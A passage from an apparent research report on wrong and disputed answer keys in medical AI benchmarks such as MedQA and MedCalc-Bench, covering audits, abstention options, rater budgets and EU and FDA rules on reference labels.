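The test includes only questions on which the two models disagree and one of them matches the answer key. This selection can also raise the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and two models each answer 97% of the sound questions correctly, with independent errors. About 6% of the sound questions enter the test (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). If each model matches a wrong key half the time, 50% of the questions with wrong keys enter it. The share of wrong keys then rises from 3% to 21%. The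 effect is smaller for weaker models, because they disagree on many more of the sound questions.

When a question's answer key is wrong, the better method can get the worse score. If one model persuades the other of the right answer, Jiang and colleagues would count the result as an "agreement trap", their term for two models settling on a wrong answer. In an ordinary debate, neither model can change sides, so the judge may still pick the key's wrong answer and be marked correct.

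Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a simpler method with 192 non-experts, who discussed questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This had no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Errors in the answer key would also be concentrated among these questions. If the key was wrong and the model was right, a person whom the arguments led away from the right answer would count as a success. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

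Few studies have tested debate on medical questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading AI arguments, without access to the sources. Scientists agreed more about some claims than others, but each claim had a fixed label of "true" or "false". A judge who correctly concluded that the evidence was unsettled could not express this in the verdict. Developers may also use such verdicts for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for rewarding a stronger model.

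Researchers could test a medical critic without the answer key by using cases with a later biopsy or another firm result. Physicians would answer each case, read the critic's objections and answer again. Researchers could then count how often the objections moved physicians towards the confirmed diagnosis and how often away from it. For choices between reasonable treatments, where no such result exists, a separate panel could judge whether each objection was factually correct and important, without having to agree on one best treatment.

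## Does correcting or deleting disputed questions solve the problem?

Deleting or correcting disputed questions removes many wrong labels, but neither solves the whole problem. Deletion makes the test a cleaner measure of medical knowledge, but it also removes the cases where a clinician most needs a warning. Correction usually covers only the questions that someone had a reason to check. A redesigned test can keep the disputed questions and change what counts as a right answer, though physicians may disagree about the new labels too.

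### What deletion did to a MedQA score

Deleting the MedQA questions that physicians had unanimously rejected raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%. When Saab and colleagues let a majority vote decide instead, it reached 92.9%. The percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Rule for deletion | Questions left | Misses left | Questions deleted | Misses deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
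| None | 1,273 | 113 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous vote | 1,179 | 97 | 94 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 1,007 | 71 | 266 | 42 |

Med-Gemini had missed about 42 of the 266 questions deleted under the majority rule (16%), compared with 7% of the rest. Wrong keys would produce this gap, but so would hard questions with correct keys, because generalist physicians are more likely to dispute those. These results therefore don't show how much of the rise to 92.9% came from better labels and how much from an easier test.

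Removing a fifth of the questions barely reduces precision. The margin of error from the choice of questions is about ±1.6 percentage points for both the full set and the smallest one.

The best argument for deletion comes from tests of error detection. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong keys, a perfect confidence estimator had an observed AUROC of 0.75. Deleting exactly those 30 questions raises the observed AUROC to 1.0. If the audit finds only 20 of them, and the model is right on the other ten, it rises only to 0.87.

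The argument against deletion is that doctors still see disputed cases. About half of the questions that Google's physicians unanimously rejected lacked information, and doctors often have to act before a test result arrives. Suppose a model gives high confidence to 700 answers on agreed questions, 14 of them wrong, and to 100 answers on disputed ones, 30 of which specialists would reject. If the disputed questions are deleted, the error rate among confident answers is 2%. In a clinic that sees both kinds of case in the same proportions, it would be 5.5% overall and 30% on the disputed cases.

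Which set of questions to use depends on the purpose. Questions that experts agree on are better for comparing two models' knowledge, but a hospital deciding which answers to leave unchecked also needs the disputed ones. Reporting scores on both sets, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend for levels of expert agreement, serves both purposes with little extra work. A copying error in the answer key isn't a real dispute, and someone can simply correct it.

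### Checking only the model's mistakes

Correcting an answer key takes the least work when reviewers check only the questions on which a model's answer differs from it. This one-sided auditing misses every error where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. Model A gives the right answer on 25 of those questions and the key's wrong answer on the other five. It also answers 940 of the other 970 questions correctly. Physicians review the 55 questions on which Model A and the key differ, and correct the key on 25 of them. They don't review the five remaining errors because Model A's answers match the key.

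Model B also answers 940 of the sound questions correctly, and it is right on all 30 with wrong keys.

| | Original key | After the audit | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Model B | 94.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

The audit brings both scores closer to their true values, but it overstates Model A's score by half a point and still ranks Model A above the better model. Reviewing only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its score but can't lower it. A developer who audits a benchmark using only its own model's apparent mistakes therefore gains an advantage, even if every correction is medically sound.

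Auditors can reduce this bias by also reviewing the questions that other models miss. Model B differs from the key on all five remaining wrong keys, so reviewing its misses would reveal them. But models trained on similar data may share errors, so auditors also need to check a random sample of questions on which the models and the key agree. If they check 200 of Model A's 945 agreements, they will find about one of the five wrong keys on average. If they find none, the error rate among the agreements could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 14 questions, but that would limit how much the score could be inflated.

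### Models that correct the key

The audit of MedCalc-Bench left a similar gap. Its physicians concentrated on answers where the old and new labels differed most, so an error that appeared in both labels would remain.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* then used the new labels to score four leading models from early 2026. On the 887 questions with new labels, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels.

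Much of that increase is probably real, because physicians supported the new label far more often than the old one in the disputed cases. But the new key also favours models that make the same mistakes as Gemini. And the 887 questions leave out the 160 on which Gemini's runs did not agree enough, many of which are probably hard for other models too.

When a physician's answer showed that Gemini had systematically misapplied a clinical score, the auditors also revised Gemini's labels on unreviewed questions about that score, so one physician's correction could repair many labels. To measure the remaining errors, physicians would have to recompute the answers to a random sample of questions, including ones on which the old and new labels agree. It would also help to use labelling models from several developers and to report separately the scores of any model related to a labeller.

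### Credit for "cannot be determined"

A benchmark maker can keep a question that lacks information and accept "cannot be determined" as the right answer. *When Confidence Fails*, from August 2026, tested whether models would choose such an option. The researchers replaced the right option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and left the question text unchanged.

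| Model | Accuracy on intact questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

The last two columns are for the altered questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the intact questions but abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% on the intact questions to 69% on the altered ones, so a clinic that checked low-confidence answers would have caught most of the model's errors anyway.

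However, the abstention option isn't quite accurate, because the questions contain as much information as before and lack only the right answer. If a question asks which nerve supplies the chewing muscles and the fifth nerve is no longer listed, someone who knows the answer would look for "none of these". Some exam questions also ask for the best of the listed options, and when the best is gone, choosing the next best is reasonable. If the original key was wrong, the researchers removed a wrong answer and may have left the right one in place, so a model that chose the right answer would count as failing.

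Better wording and newer models give lower failure rates. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might apply. On 300 MedQA questions, four recent models chose a wrong option 8–16% of the time. On 200 MedMCQA questions, they did so 25–41% of the time, compared with 62–81% in the August study. The models, the wording and the hint all differed between the two studies, so we can't tell which mattered most.

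The problem remains for harder questions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers among the models tested but still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions from the image part of MedXpertQA.

Automatic editing can also create new answer-key errors. Afrasyab removed the patient descriptions from questions and marked "There is not enough information to answer this question" as the correct answer. The models chose a different answer on 9–22% of the MedQA questions but on 86–92% of the MedMCQA questions. Many MedMCQA questions are short and can be answered without a description, so for these the new key was wrong and the models were marked down for answering correctly. A physician has to confirm that an edited question is unanswerable.

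A fair test must also penalise needless abstention, because a model that always declines would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, gives each question in two versions, one with the right answer and one without, and counts abstaining on the first as a failure. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), which uses 2,382 medical questions, separately reports how often models choose "none of the above" on questions they had answered correctly in the original form. This helps distinguish a failure to abstain from a lack of medical knowledge.

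Even a correct abstention may not reflect real doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and that unrelated words in its place had a similar effect. On multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, adding "Unknown" changed little, so medical benchmarks in that format may be less affected.

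The scoring rule also affects whether a model should answer or abstain. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Benchmark makers can set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

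### Free text brings the disagreement back

In a conversation, a model has no abstention option to choose, so someone has to judge whether its reply was cautious enough. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good reply would point out that text was missing, ask a question or qualify its advice.

Two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the replies. One considered 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74% (kappa = 0.47). Four LLM judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four LLM judges accepted. Physicians still disagreed on the label after the question changed from "Is this answer right?" to "Is this answer cautious enough?"

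The choice of LLM judge could also change the ranking. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it rated 14% of them overconfident, but the other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident on average. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, which explains part of the gap.

Some of the disagreement came from the edits. In Afrasyab's own review of the 33 prompts behind the clinicians' sample, 14 were still answerable after the cut, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that didn't call for medical caution. Physicians could create more realistic gaps by removing one relevant fact, such as a pregnancy or a kidney problem, and leaving a complete sentence.

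### Accepting several answers or adding the missing facts

For an ambiguous question, the answer key can list every acceptable option. If both B and D are reasonable treatments, a model gets credit for either. This is easy to add to an existing benchmark, but with four options it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A model that recognises both treatments as acceptable also gets no extra credit. Asking the model to select all acceptable options would test whether it recognises both.

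The list of acceptable answers needs a rule for what to include. If one physician's approval is enough, careless ratings will gradually add too many answers. Requiring approval from two physicians and a written reason would exclude many of the careless additions, but it could also exclude an option that only a specialist knows is safe.

Adding the missing fact can sometimes repair an underspecified question. For example, the MedQA question about a patient with chest pain, low blood pressure and an irregular pulse was missing the patient's ECG. If the original image can't be found, a physician could describe a plausible ECG. But different ECGs call for different treatments, so whoever writes the description also decides the answer, and another physician should check that the description and answer match.

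The incomplete version is also worth keeping alongside the complete one. The correct answer to the complete version would be a treatment, while the correct answer to the incomplete version could be "obtain an ECG" or "cannot be determined". A model that confidently gives the same treatment for both has not accounted for the missing evidence.

### Dated versions

Correcting a benchmark's labels changes what its scores mean, so readers can't compare two scores without knowing which labels produced them. On MedCalc-Bench, scores differed by 16 to 23 points between label sets. The benchmark's makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 while the Stanford auditors were finishing their work on version 1.0. The auditors stayed with 1.0 because most published scores used it. They also concluded that the MedCalc-Bench results from Anthropic's January 2026 healthcare launch had probably used the original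 labels.

The auditors argue that benchmarks should be "living documents" with clear version histories. For each change, a useful history would record the old and new answers, the date, the source, the reason and the individual ratings. For a guideline question, it would also include the guideline's version. Benchmark users could then distinguish corrections of old mistakes from changes in medical practice.

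Frequent updates make it harder to compare new models with old ones unless researchers save the models' answers, which they can rescore against a new key without running the models again. But an old model's answer may have been right when it was written, so a lower score on a later version can reflect outdated knowledge rather than an earlier error. Researchers can make this visible by reporting the scores on both versions.

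### More raters or more questions?

All these repairs need physicians' time. Suppose a benchmark maker can pay for 900 ratings of each model's answers, which would take about 64 hours at Google's average of 255 seconds per rating. Suppose also that each physician judges 80% of answers correctly, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The table shows the results for a model that is truly right 90% of the time.

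| | 900 questions, one rating each | 300 questions, three each | 100 questions, nine each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Margin of error from sampling | ±2.9 points | ±4.4 points | ±6.3 points |
| Measured lead over a model with 85% true accuracy | 3.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Lead divided by its standard error | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
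| Observed AUROC of a perfect confidence estimator | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Nine ratings per question work best here for measuring one model's accuracy. With one rating per question, the estimate is precise but 16 points too low. The same is true for the level of an AUROC.

Using more questions works slightly better for ranking two models. Random label errors shrink both models' scores toward 50%, but the larger sample more than compensates. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. None of the three plans would reliably detect a five-point difference, because detection usually requires a lead of about two standard errors.

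Under adjudication, a third physician rates a question only when the first two disagree, so 900 ratings cover about 388 questions instead of 300, with the same label accuracy. The maker could also set aside some ratings for a random sample of the answers on which the first two agree.

These figures depend on the physicians' accuracy. If they are right 95% of the time, one rating per question is often enough. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the money for extra ratings is better spent on a specialist or a biopsy result. When several answers are acceptable, extra ratings are useful mainly for measuring how opinion is divided.

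### What regulators ask of reference labels

The EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026). Developers must also manage how they label and update the data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and identify gaps. The quality standard includes the labels, according to an explanatory recital reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 67*.

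Article 10 does not require perfect labels or set a minimum number of raters or a maximum error rate. Gitau argues that the act does not define quality for cases where the right annotation is ambiguous, and that standards for each medical field must do so. A developer could reasonably argue either that a single label chosen by vote for a borderline cell is "free of errors" or that it hides the disagreement the data should record.

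The requirement applies to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover a public benchmark such as MedQA unless a developer uses it as data for such a system. An AI system can be high-risk because of its connection to a product covered by the laws listed in the act's Annex I, which in the original 2024 text include the laws on medical devices (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for AI in these products apply from 2 August 2028, and most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply were still in development in October 2026.

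Some duties may also become narrower for particular products, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lets the Commission limit specific requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

The US Food and Drug Administration is more explicit about uncertainty in its nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software. The agency asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the standard, manufacturers should also describe how they collected and combined the clinicians' judgements and how much those judgements varied.
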